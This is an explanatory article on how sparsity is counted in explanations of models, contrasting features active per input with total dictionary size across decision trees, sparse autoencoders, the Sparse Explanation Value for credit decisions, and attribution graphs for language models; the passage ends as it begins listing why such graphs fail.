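# Per-input sparsity and global sparsity in explanations of neural networks

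## Two ways to count the features in an explanation

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a model arrives at its outputs. Researchers in the field broadly agree that a good explanation should be sparse, meaning that it should use few parts, but they agree less about which parts to count. One can count the parts that matter for a single input, such as one patient or one word of a text, or every part the explanation needs across all the inputs the model might receive. In some explanations of language models, the second count is at least a hundred thousand times the first, and researchers disagree about whether both have to be small.

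Decision trees have the same gap. A decision tree puts a case through a series of yes-or-no tests (is the patient over 60, is her blood pressure above 140) until it reaches a leaf, which gives the prediction. A tree that is 10 tests deep on every branch has 1,023 tests, but each patient goes through only 10 of them. A doctor can see why the model put one patient in the high-risk group by reading those 10 tests, but would have to read all 1,023 to see how it treats patients in general. If the tree is 20 tests deep, each patient goes through 20 tests, while the whole tree has more than a million.

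Even here, the count means little until one knows what is being counted. The 1,023 tests may use only fifteen variables, each many times with different thresholds, so someone who counts variables will call the same tree small.

### Features, superposition and dictionaries

The usual unit of explanation is the feature, which in a simple model is an input variable such as age. In a neural network, researchers have to search for the features because of how networks store information.

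A neural network passes each input through layers of units called neurons. The numbers that a layer's neurons produce for an input are the layer's activations. A language model computes activations for every token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a neuron's activation often can't be read as the strength of a single concept. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) gives one suspected reason, superposition, in which a network that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over many of them.

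The superposition hypothesis depends on sparsity. A layer with 768 neurons has room for only 768 directions at right angles to each other, but for many thousands that are nearly at right angles. Two concepts on nearly perpendicular directions interfere a little when both occur. If only a few of the thousands occur at any one time, the interference stays small, and the network can represent more concepts than it has neurons. The hypothesis therefore implies that the network itself holds few concepts per input and a great many in total.

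A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model that tries to undo the smearing. It takes a layer's activations x for one token and approximates them as a weighted sum of directions from a long list:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

Each direction d is a feature, the weight f(x) is how strongly that feature is active on this token, and b is a fixed offset. Training pushes the SAE to reconstruct x accurately while keeping nearly all the weights at zero. The m directions together form the dictionary, and m is usually much larger than the number of neurons. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept, but the training procedure doesn't ensure this. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) say they make no guarantee that the features an SAE finds are the true factors behind the data.

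### Rows and columns

Both ways of counting are easiest to see in a table with inputs as rows and features as columns, with a 1 wherever a feature is active. Here is a made-up one:

| | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C | Feature D | Feature E | Active in the row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Input 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Input 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
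| Input 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Firing frequency | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | |

Per-input sparsity is the number of features active on one input, counted along a row. Researchers call this count L0 and usually report its average over many inputs, which is 2 here. A lower L0 means a sparser explanation. Global size is the number of columns with at least one entry, which is 4 here because feature E never fires. A feature's firing frequency is the share of inputs on which it is active.

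The average L0 always equals the sum of the firing frequencies. The table has eight 1s. Adding them up row by row and dividing by the four inputs gives 2, and adding them up column by column and dividing by four gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0, which is also 2. Nothing in the argument depends on the size of the table, so for any dictionary with firing frequencies p₁ to pₘ,

average L0 = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ.

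The same rule holds for the decision tree. Every patient goes through the test at the top, the two tests on the next level split the patients between them, and so on down the tree. Each level therefore contributes exactly 1, and the ten levels contribute 10.

The average L0 alone therefore does not determine the number of features. An L0 of 50 could come from 100 features that each fire on half of all tokens, or from 5 million features that each fire once in 100,000 tokens. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a testbed of artificial data with some 16,000 known features, set how often each feature should occur, with base probabilities between 0.4 and 0.0005, and those choices fixed the average L0 at 34. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B, instead fixed the number of active features at 50 in both narrow and wide dictionaries. Features in the wider dictionaries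 tended to fire less often, because the same 50 firings per token were spread over more features.

*ELROND* (2026), a study of image-generating models, trained six SAEs on the same 50,000 inputs with 32 active features per input, doubling the dictionary size each time from 2,048 to 65,536 entries. Measured by L0 alone, the six explanations are equally sparse, but the number of features that fired at least once rose from 1,497 to 9,228.

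The same figures show that the length of a dictionary can overstate global size. In *ELROND*, 73% of the entries in the smallest dictionary fired at least once, but only 14% of those in the largest did. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that only 12 million features were alive in a 34-million-feature dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained in 2024. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that only 50 of 4,096 features ever activated, and cautions that this might reflect either a compact code or a collapse in training.

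The count also depends on the sample size and the threshold for calling a feature active. A feature that fires once in ten million tokens will look dead in a sample of 100,000, the sample size *Llama Scope* uses to call a feature inactive. Some SAEs leave many features at tiny non-zero values, which inflates L0. Zhang and Wang therefore also report how many of the strongest features it takes to reach 75% or 95% of the total activation on an input.

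### Either property without the other

In *Probabilistic Conceptual Explainers*, Wang, Tan and Wang (2024) treat sparsity (few concepts matter for each prediction) and parsimony (few concepts exist in total) as separate requirements for explaining image models. They use two toy datasets of three images each to show that neither property implies the other.

In one dataset, the dictionary has four concepts. Image 1 activates only concept 1, image 2 only concept 2 and image 3 only concept 3. Concept 4 is the average of the other three, so it is redundant. This is sparsity without parsimony, because each image has a short explanation but the dictionary is longer than necessary. The other dataset has three concepts, none of them redundant. Image 1 is half concept 1 and half concept 2, image 2 mixes concepts 1 and 3, and image 3 mixes concepts 2 and 3. Wang and colleagues find parsimony without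 sparsity here, since every image needs two of the three concepts.

The four-concept example is a little weaker than it looks. No image activates concept 4, so both datasets have a global size of 3 if we count the features ever used, and they differ only in their L0 values, 1 and 2. The point is clearer if each of a thousand images has its own concept, because L0 stays at 1 while the global size reaches 1,000. Every explanation is then as short as possible, but the dictionary has only memorised the images.

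Wang and colleagues measure sparsity as the share of concepts that are near zero on an image, which is one third in the three-concept dataset. This measure can also mislead, because adding a hundred concepts that no image uses would raise the share to 98%, although each image would still need the same two concepts. L0, which counts the concepts an image uses, would stay at 2.

Neuroscientists drew a related distinction much earlier. Population sparseness describes how few neurons respond to one stimulus, and lifetime sparseness describes how few stimuli one neuron responds to. Papers on smell (*Target-dependent routing of sensory information in the olfactory system*) and visual motion (*Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning*), for example, calculate both with the same formula, applied across neurons for a given stimulus and across stimuli for a given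 neuron. In several model codes for natural images, the usual measure of lifetime sparseness was uncorrelated with population sparseness.

Population sparseness corresponds to L0 and lifetime sparseness to firing frequency, but neither is the same as global size. Zhang and Wang observe that people also sometimes conflate the row and column views of SAEs. This is an easy mistake to make because a training penalty on overall activity lowers both L0 and firing frequencies.

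### Two other numbers that go by the name of sparsity

Weight sparsity measures how many of a network's weights, the adjustable numbers that connect its neurons, are not zero. In a linear model, the distinction between this count and the per-input and global counts hardly matters. If 5 of 1,000 variables have non-zero weights, every prediction uses the same five, so all three counts are five. In a deep network, the counts can differ. An engineer can set nine tenths of the weights to zero and still have most of the neurons respond to every input, and an SAE with a tiny L0 may have no zero weights.

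The other number is how many parts take part in one task, such as closing brackets or completing acronyms. In the table, it is the number of columns with an entry anywhere in a block of rows, so it lies between the count for a single row and the size of the whole dictionary. If the decision tree begins by testing whether the patient is over 60, then explaining how it treats all patients over 60 takes 512 of the 1,023 tests. Sometimes the task count is close to the global count. In *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents*, the sets of features active in any two of nine tasks overlapped by 91% on average, so each task used most of the 50 live features.

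A single prompt covers many rows, one for each token. Ameisen and colleagues graph the features active on one prompt and their effects on each other. Even after they prune about nine tenths of the nodes, hundreds often remain. An L0 of a hundred per token therefore doesn't mean that a hundred features explain an answer.

### Three real pairs

The table below gives both counts for three published explanations of language models. The first is an SAE that Bloom released for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with figures from Ayonrinde and colleagues. The second is a decomposition of a network's weights from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026). The third uses cross-layer transcoders, relatives of the SAE that imitate part of the network's computation, which Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained on the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

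| Explanation | Active per token | In total | What one unit is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAE on layer 8 of GPT-2 | 65 | 25,000 in the dictionary | A direction in one layer's activations |
| Goodfire's parameter decomposition | 205 | 9,972 in use, of 38,912 | A simple (rank-one) piece of one weight matrix |
| Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders | About 100 | 300,000 to 30 million, depending on the version | A feature that reads at one layer and writes to that layer and all later ones |

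The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because their units differ. The 65 covers one layer of GPT-2, while the 205 covers 24 weight matrices in all four layers of Goodfire's model, or about nine pieces per matrix. Because of this problem, Bushnaq and colleagues compare their method with transcoders by counting active units per module, active units per reconstructed layer output, and total parameters inside the active units. The totals are also counted differently, since Goodfire's 9,972 leaves out pieces that were practically never needed, while the other two are dictionary sizes. Ameisen and colleagues give "about a hundred" as an order of magnitude for their transcoders in general, so it may not apply exactly to the dictionary of 30 million.

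In each row, the number of features active on a token is much smaller than the total. A token activates about 0.3% of the GPT-2 dictionary and 2% of Goodfire's live pieces. If a token also activates about a hundred features in the largest Anthropic dictionary, the share there is about one in 300,000. Goodfire's network has only 67 million parameters, tiny by present standards, yet its description has almost ten thousand parts.

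## Short explanations of single decisions from models that are not sparse

Someone who wants to understand one prediction may not need to know about the thousands of parts of the model that played no role in it. The clearest case for this view comes from models outside deep learning that make decisions about people. If a bank rejects a loan application, the applicant wants to know what in her file led to the rejection. It makes no difference to her whether the bank's model has 10 coefficients or 1,000, and she will probably never see the model.

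In *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue against their field's habit of measuring sparsity over the whole model, for example by counting the non-zero coefficients of a linear model or the leaves of a decision tree. A co-author, Cynthia Rudin of Duke University, had herself written about models that are sparse in this sense. Researchers usually want sparsity because people can only keep about seven things in mind at once. But this limits the length of the explanation a person has to read, and an applicant only has to read the explanation of her own decision.

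Sun and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a large loan to an applicant with a job, a bank account and no criminal record because she has no credit history. The missing history outweighs everything in her favour, so one fact explains the refusal, however many variables the model contains. They call this property decision sparsity and measure it with the Sparse Explanation Value (SEV).

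### How the Sparse Explanation Value works

SEV applies to a classifier f that outputs 1 or 0, such as high risk or low risk. The query x is the person whose prediction needs explaining, and f(x) = 1. SEV compares x with a reference x̃, a typical person whom the model classifies as 0. The reference has the average value of each numerical variable and the most common value of each categorical variable.

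Now mix the two people. For each of the p variables, take either the query's value or the reference's value, and record the choice in a list b of ones (query) and zeros (reference). The mixed person is

x_b = b ⊙ x + (1 − b) ⊙ x̃,

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. There are 2ᵖ such mixtures, and one can picture them as the corners of a p-dimensional cube, or hypercube, in which neighbouring corners differ in one variable. The query sits at the corner of all ones and the reference at the corner of all zeros. SEV comes in two versions:

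- SEV+ is the smallest number of the query's values that, put into the reference, turn the prediction from 0 to 1.
- SEV− is the smallest number of the reference's values that, put into the query, turn the prediction from 1 to 0.

Sun and colleagues illustrate both with a credit model that has three variables, so the cube has eight corners. The applicant rents, wants to borrow more than $10,000 and has no education beyond high school. The reference has a mortgage, wants to borrow $5,000 to $10,000 and has a bachelor's degree.

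| Housing | Loan | Education | Predicted risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mortgage | $5–10k | Bachelor's | Low (the reference) |
| Mortgage | $5–10k | High school | Low |
| Rent | $5–10k | Bachelor's | Low |
| Rent | $5–10k | High school | High |
| Mortgage | Over $10k | Bachelor's | High |
| Mortgage | Over $10k | High school | High |
| Rent | Over $10k | Bachelor's | High |
| Rent | Over $10k | High school | High (the applicant) |

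SEV+ starts from the reference in the top row. Raising the loan above $10,000 is enough to make the reference high risk, so SEV+ is 1. SEV− starts from her row at the bottom. No single change makes her low risk, because the three rows that differ from hers in one variable are all high risk. Two changes are enough, for instance a mortgage and a smaller loan, or a smaller loan and a degree, so SEV− is 2.

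The model in the table predicts high risk exactly when the loan is over $10,000 or the applicant both rents and has only a high-school education. The two numbers differ because the size of her loan was enough to get her rejected, but the model can also reject applicants based on the other two features. If the bank tells her only that the loan was too large, and she reapplies for $8,000, the model will reject her again because she rents and has only a high-school education.

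SEV can also be much smaller than L0. A linear model with 20 non-zero coefficients has an L0 of 20 for every applicant, but SEV can still be 1, because it leaves out variables that merely contributed to the decision.

To find the value, a program checks all mixtures with one change, then all those with two, and so on until the prediction flips. This is quick when explanations are short. With 23 variables, finding an explanation of length 4 takes at most about 11,000 checks, out of more than 8 million possible mixtures.

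### Dense models with short explanations

The main test uses the Adult data, census records of 32,561 people, to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Sun and colleagues trained two ordinary linear models on it, one with an L1 penalty, which pushes many coefficients to exactly zero, and one with an L2 penalty, which shrinks coefficients but rarely makes them zero. They also trained two linear models with an extra term that rewards a low SEV+.

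| Linear model on the Adult data | Coefficients that are zero | Mean SEV+ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 penalty | 87.9% | 1.95 |
| L2 penalty | 0.09% | 2.30 |
| Trained for low SEV+, two versions | 0% | 1.00 |

The globally sparse model gives shorter explanations than the ordinary dense one, but only by about a third of a variable per person. The two models with the shortest explanations have no zero coefficients. An appendix table gives one of them a mean explanation length of 1.10 variables instead of 1.00. All the models were 84% to 85% accurate. So a model's decisions can have short explanations even if the model isn't globally sparse.

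Ordinary models often have low SEVs without special training. On German credit data with 20 variables, a linear model, a small neural network and a set of boosted decision trees all had a mean SEV+ between 1.00 and 1.10 and a mean SEV− below 2. But on MIMIC-III, a set of intensive-care records used to predict death in hospital, boosted trees had a mean SEV+ of 5.26 with only 14 variables.

Sun and colleagues say that training can lower SEV without sacrificing accuracy. Their appendix supports this less well for some datasets than for others:

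| Data and model | Measure | Mean SEV, before and after training for it | Test accuracy, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult, neural network | SEV+ | 2.97 → 1.01 | 0.86 → 0.84 |
| German credit, boosted trees | SEV− | 1.50 → 1.17 | 0.74 → 0.74 |
| MIMIC-III, boosted trees | SEV+ | 5.26 → 3.27 | 0.90 → 0.89 |
| FICO home loans, boosted trees | SEV− | 3.58 → 1.84 | 0.73 → 0.69 |
| Diabetes readmission, linear model | SEV− | 1.53 → 1.00 | 0.62 → 0.56 |

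Six points of accuracy is a lot to lose to shorten the average explanation by half a variable, especially when the model's accuracy was 62% to begin with.

In a linear model, changing one variable is enough to flip the reference's prediction if the variable's weight times its difference from the reference exceeds g, the reference's distance from the decision threshold. The cases that need two or more variables therefore lie in a box whose side along variable j has length |g/βⱼ|, where βⱼ is the weight. One of the two training methods shrinks this box's volume. A weight close to zero makes one side very long, so the method favours dense models, which is probably why none of the coefficients it produced were zero.

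The box also shrinks if g does, meaning that the typical person moves closer to the threshold, and some of the gain may come from this. A separate penalty keeps the typical person on their own side, but at the suggested setting it allows a score of up to 0.45 where the threshold is 0.5. If the typical person is borderline, almost any unusual value can push them over the threshold, so the explanation "your education did it" is true but rather fragile.

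### How much depends on the reference

The choice of reference can change both SEV+ and SEV− while the model and the applicant stay the same. Suppose a linear model with three variables gives an applicant a score of 20, and any score above zero means refusal. Suppose also that the reference scores −4 and each variable accounts for 8 of the 24 points between them. Changing one of the reference's variables to the applicant's value raises the reference's score to 4, so SEV+ is 1. Changing two of the applicant's variables to the reference's values lowers the applicant's score only to 4, so all three must change and SEV− is 3. If the reference instead scores −100 and each variable accounts for 40 of the 120 points, SEV+ is 3 and SEV− is 1.

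This also happened on real data when Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024), in *Improving Decision Sparsity*, moved the reference closer to the decision boundary for a linear model on the FICO data. The mean SEV− rose from 2.76 to 4.95, and the share of applicants who needed six or more changes rose from 0% to 32%.

The reference can still make explanations more sensible, though. The 2024 paper that introduced SEV compares it with DiCE, a method that searches for altered versions of a case that get the opposite prediction. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants reoffend, DiCE suggested that one defendant would count as low risk if he had five juvenile crimes instead of one. That explanation is nonsense, even though it changes only one variable. SEV−, which moves each case towards a typical low-risk person, suggested one prior crime instead of two. Changing few variables is evidently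 not enough, and *FCx* (2026), a newer method for generating altered cases, treats it as one of several aims, along with feasibility and causal coherence.

A single average reference has its own absurdities. For a 21-year-old with three years of credit history, SEV could suggest that fifteen years would have changed the decision, which would mean that he had started borrowing at six. The follow-up therefore changes the reference in three ways:

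- It groups the people on the other side of the decision into clusters and compares each applicant with the centre of the nearest cluster.
- It lets a reference shift slightly, within set limits, towards values that the model scores lower, which tends to shorten explanations.
- For decision trees, it uses every leaf with the opposite prediction as a possible reference and picks the one that takes the fewest changes to reach.

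With cluster-based references, the mean SEV− of the linear FICO model fell from 2.76 to 2.21, but on the Adult data it rose from 1.18 to 1.34, since a nearer reference can make explanations longer. The number of references is kept small so that an expert can check them all beforehand. This matters most for the shifting reference, because otherwise someone could adjust it without limit to make explanations shorter.

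Sun, Wang and Rudin searched small decision trees that were nearly as accurate as the best one and found some with a mean SEV− of 1.00. These trees are sparse both globally and per input, so there may be little reason to give up global sparsity on data like these.

Another approach replaces the reference with a probability distribution over cases. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), an explanation is a set of weights on at most k variables, and it is good if random cases with the same weighted sum as the query get nearly the same output. This approach doesn't need a single typical person, but somebody still has to choose the distribution.

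### Whose reasons are they?

SEV needs variables that mean something on their own, so Sun and colleagues recommend it for tabular data, where a variable might be a person's age or income. An explanation that named only pixel 4,071 would be short but useless. Even in tabular data, some mixtures of values describe people who could not exist, because the variables depend on one another. Ruling those out requires knowing the causal relationships between the variables.

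Two people can also get different reasons from the same model. In one example from the German credit data, the model would have rated an applicant low risk if she had wanted the money for a radio or television instead of a new car, or if she had no checking account instead of an empty one. In another, a 24-year-old renter would have qualified as low risk with a 19-month loan instead of a 36-month one, or at age 36. This suits the applicants, since their circumstances differ, but neither explanation describes the bank's policy, and someone who collected a few of them would still have to work out how they fit together.

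The renter has two explanations of equal length, and a bank might well prefer to give him the one about the loan term. Sun and colleagues offer a restricted version of SEV that leaves out variables applicants can't change, such as age, which they concede may hide a model's biases. The renter would never learn from it that his age counted. On COMPAS, excluding age and gender also left 34% of the predictions with no explanation, because no combination of the remaining changes flipped them. Training for the restricted measure cut this to about 3%, while test accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.65.

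One could go further and fit a small separate model to each applicant, using mostly data from people like her. Sun and colleagues object that this would in effect give each person their own credit-scoring model, with no guarantee that the models agreed with each other. SEV avoids this problem because it only runs the bank's model on altered versions of the application, so two applicants with identical files get the same decision and the same set of shortest explanations. The cluster version is slightly less consistent, because two nearly identical applicants may fall into different clusters and be compared with different references, though the same model still scores both.

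### When the whole model is harder to explain than one decision, and when it is easier

SEV+ finds variables that are enough to produce the prediction when all the others have typical values. A sufficient reason is a set of variables that is enough whatever values the others take. Any sufficient reason also works for SEV+, so SEV+ is never larger than the smallest sufficient reason. In the credit example, the loan size is enough in both senses, because the model rates every applicant who wants more than $10,000 as high risk.

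*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) uses sufficient reasons to compare explaining one prediction with explaining a whole model. A set of variables is globally sufficient if it is a sufficient reason for every possible input. Suppose a model with four yes-or-no variables outputs 1 when 5a + b + c + d is at least 3. Every input with a = 1 has a one-variable explanation. But when a is 0, the output is 1 only if b, c and d are all 1, so the smallest globally sufficient set contains all four variables.

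Bassan and colleagues then ask how much computation such explanations take in the worst case. They cover decision diagrams (a generalisation of decision trees), perceptrons (linear classifiers like the one above) and multilayer neural networks. Below, "easy" means that a method exists whose running time grows moderately (polynomially) with the size of the problem. "Hard" means that no such method exists unless certain widely believed conjectures, such as P ≠ NP, are false.

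| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is this set of variables sufficient? | Easy for both | Harder globally | Hard for both |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k variables? | Harder locally | Harder globally | Harder locally |
| Is this variable redundant? | Harder locally | Hard for both | Harder locally |
| Is this variable necessary? | Easy for both | Easy for both | Harder globally |
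| What share of settings of the other variables keeps the prediction? | Easy for both | Hard for both | Hard for both |

The perceptron matches the common intuition that a single decision is easier to explain than a whole model. For one applicant, a program can rank the variables by how strongly they push towards the prediction, then add them one at a time until the remaining variables can't reverse it, whatever their values. Showing that a set of variables is sufficient for every applicant is harder, because the program has to rule out exceptions among all possible applicants. Bassan and colleagues prove that this is as hard as showing that no selection from a list of numbers adds up to a given total, a problem with no known method that is fast on every list. So even a linear model, the textbook example of an interpretable model, can be hard to explain as a whole.

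A variable is necessary for one of a neural network's predictions if changing that variable alone can change the output. If the variables are yes-or-no, one extra run of the network is enough to check this, but checking whether a variable is necessary for every input is hard.

In decision diagrams and neural networks, the smallest sufficient set of variables is harder to find for a single prediction than for the whole model. A single prediction can have exponentially many minimal sufficient sets, meaning sets that stop being sufficient if any variable is dropped, and they may differ in size. Finding the smallest means searching through them, and in a neural network even checking one candidate is hard. The whole model has only one minimal sufficient set, so a program can find it by starting with all the variables and trying to drop each one once, in any order.

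The unique global set contains exactly the variables that can ever change the output on their own. It lists what the model uses but doesn't show how, so it doesn't make a neural network easier to understand as a whole than in a single case. For a network that uses all its inputs, the global explanation is the full list of inputs, which is easy to state but uninformative.

The results show that a problem can be easy at one level and harder at the other. Of the fifteen comparisons in the table, three are harder globally, four are harder locally and eight fall in the same complexity class both ways. These classes describe worst-case difficulty. A perceptron with ten yes-or-no inputs has only 1,024 possible cases, so a laptop can check them all almost instantly, even if the problem is hard for larger perceptrons.

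Global explanations still take a lot of computation when a few errors are allowed. The algorithm in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) looks for a global explanation with at most k variables and estimates their influence from samples. If the variables are yes-or-no, its formula requires four times as many samples per estimate each time k increases by one. The paper's experiments used a hundredth of the samples that its proof requires.

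Global sparsity in the number of interactions between variables can also make it practical to find the shortest explanation of a single decision. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) studies neural networks that add up separate functions of small groups of variables. If the model contains few of these groups, an algorithm can find a provably smallest sufficient set for each input. On nine tabular datasets, these sets were substantially smaller than those from two greedy methods, which stop once they can't drop any further variable. The algorithm was also faster on most of the datasets.

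## Few active features per token in language models

A credit model has a few dozen variables, each of which is already meaningful. A language model needs to represent concepts from any subject a user might raise, but only a few of them are relevant to a single token. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada". Its activations might combine the concepts "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun", but they would not include concepts from an unrelated subject such as tax law.

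If a model represents a million separate concepts, an explanation with only a thousand features must either omit most of them or make each feature cover many unrelated ones. In the first case, the explanation fails on inputs that involve the omitted concepts. In the second, nobody can tell what a feature means when it fires. Zhang and Wang argue along these lines that the number of features has to match the number of concepts. Having too many features is also a fault, because the extra ones must be either dead or duplicates. The right number therefore depends on what the network represents, not on how much a person can read.

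On this view, a faithful dictionary of a capable model has to be very large, and its size shouldn't count against it. An English dictionary has hundreds of thousands of entries, but a reader needs at most about twenty of them to understand a sentence. It's still reasonable to ask that few features are active at a time. Zhang and Wang make this a separate requirement because a dictionary could match the model's concepts one to one and still activate thousands of features on one input, which would make the explanation too long to be useful.

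### How training limits the active features

An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activations x from the active features. In the simplest version, the encoder computes

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ),

where wᵢ and cᵢ are learned numbers and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The decoder is the weighted sum of directions from the first section, which gives the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖². If that were the only goal, the SAE could use as many features as it liked on each token, so researchers add a limit.

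The oldest method for language models adds an L1 penalty, λ(f₁ + … + fₘ), to the error. This pushes many features to zero but also weakens the rest. If a token contains one concept at strength 10 and its direction has length 1, the training loss is (10 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 10 − λ/2. With λ = 2, the SAE estimates the concept's strength as 9 instead of 10. The penalty also adds up strengths instead of counting features, so one feature at strength 10 gets the same penalty as ten features at strength 1.

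In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used a method called TopK, which keeps the k most active features on each token and sets all others to zero. L0 is therefore k, and no penalty is needed. At the same L0, TopK reconstructed activations better than the L1 method, and the gap grew with the size of the dictionary.

TopK gives the word "the" as many active features as a technical term. BatchTopK instead sets a budget for a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than others. A single input has no batch to share a budget with, so engineers have to estimate an activation threshold after training.

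JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold. It sets activations below the threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. A penalty then discourages features from exceeding their thresholds. Ameisen and colleagues use λ tanh(c‖dᵢ‖fᵢ) for each feature, where c is a constant. This penalty is zero for an inactive feature and levels off at λ for a strongly active one, so the sum over features is roughly proportional to the number of active features.

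All four methods limit the number of active features, either on each token or on average over a batch of tokens. None penalizes the length of the dictionary, m, which engineers choose before training. Choosing m and L0 also fixes the average firing frequency at L0/m, which is why the two dictionaries compared in *MetaSAEs* (2026) have identical mean firing rates.

The only part of training that acts on the whole dictionary encourages the use of more features. In Gao and colleagues' tests, up to 90% of features died without countermeasures. They therefore train dead features to reconstruct whatever the live ones missed, and start the encoder as a copy of the decoder. With both measures, only 7% of features died in their largest SAE, which had 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4.

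Gao and colleagues also point out that an infinitely long dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature and explain nothing. They therefore tested whether features were useful in other ways, such as whether they matched known concepts in 61 classification datasets and whether removing one changed only a few of the model's outputs. Longer dictionaries generally did better on these tests too. But with the 16-million-feature SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so 16 million features may be too few for a faithful explanation.

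### What researchers measure

When researchers call an SAE sparse, they nearly always mean that its L0 is low. Zhang and Wang use mean L0 as the standard measure of sparsity and firing frequencies to find dead features. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), a paper on SAEs for longer chunks of text, also reports L0 separately from the share of the dictionary that has been inactive for ten million token occurrences, which was below 0.025%. Researchers regard unused features as wasted capacity, so by this measure a dictionary is better when more of its features are used.

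L0 counts all active features equally, although some contribute much more than others. Zhang and Wang calculate a feature's dominance, its share of the total activation on an input. In SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten features that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation, and more than 30% in some SAEs. Dominance tended to be higher when L0 was lower, including in 17 of 18 groups of SAEs for GPT-2. Zhang and Wang therefore ask whether a tighter limit on L0 breaks activations down into finer concepts, or mostly silences weaker features so that a few strong ones supply more of the activation.

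### From active features to an attribution graph

An SAE lists the concepts present at one point in the network, but a list doesn't explain how the network got from the prompt to its answer. For that, Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately with neurons. Both read from the residual stream, a running total for each token, and add their results to it. A transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP's output there and at every later layer. The predicted output at layer ℓ is

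ŷ^ℓ = sum over all features i in layers 1 to ℓ of aᵢ dᵢ^ℓ,

where aᵢ is the feature's activation and dᵢ^ℓ is the direction it writes at layer ℓ. Training minimises the squared error over all layers plus the tanh penalty.

| Model | Features in the largest transcoder | Average L0 | Reconstruction error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

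So a token activates about one in 114,000 features in the small model and one in 128,000 in Haiku. Both L0 values are totals across all layers.

Larger dictionaries also explained single tokens more accurately without using more active features. In the 18-layer model, error fell as the dictionary grew, while L0 stayed about the same. In Haiku, both error and L0 fell, although Ameisen and colleagues also raised the sparsity penalty for larger dictionaries. Features from larger dictionaries received higher automated ratings for interpretability.

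*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied dictionary size and L0 separately in transcoders for the open model Qwen3-8B. Doubling the number of features lowered the reconstruction error by about 11%, and doubling the number of active features lowered it by about 9%. This is good evidence for the case above, since only the second change makes an explanation longer. However, the paper tested only a small range of dictionary sizes, from 8,192 to 32,768 features per layer.

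With a transcoder in place of the MLPs, one gets a replacement model. The largest one for the 18-layer model picked the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had restricted the test to prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, to leave out trivial cases. A model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining it, so for each prompt they build a local replacement model:

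1. They run the original model and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the factors by which it rescales its activations. Both then stay fixed.
2. They replace the MLPs with the transcoder.
3. They add an error term for each layer and token, equal to the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder missed.

The resulting model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. The attribution graph represents this model, with nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely outputs. Because attention and rescaling are fixed, the effect of one feature on another is linear, and the edge between them is the first feature's activation times a weight.

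For example, suppose a "say Austin" feature gets input from a "Texas" feature with activation 6 and weight 0.5, from a "capital" feature with activation 4 and weight 0.25, and from an error term that contributes −0.5. The edges are 3, 1 and −0.5. They add up to 3.5, and the feature fires if this sum exceeds its threshold. Most of the input comes from the "Texas" feature.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study how Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They grouped related features and found a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", which combined with "capital" to produce "Austin", and a direct shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". When they tested this in Haiku itself, suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the "say a capital" ones. When they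 replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The explanation used only a handful of feature groups from a dictionary of 30 million features, and its predictions were correct.

### Why the graphs often fail

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even there they explain only a small part of what the model does. Ameisen and colleagues describe several causes of failure:

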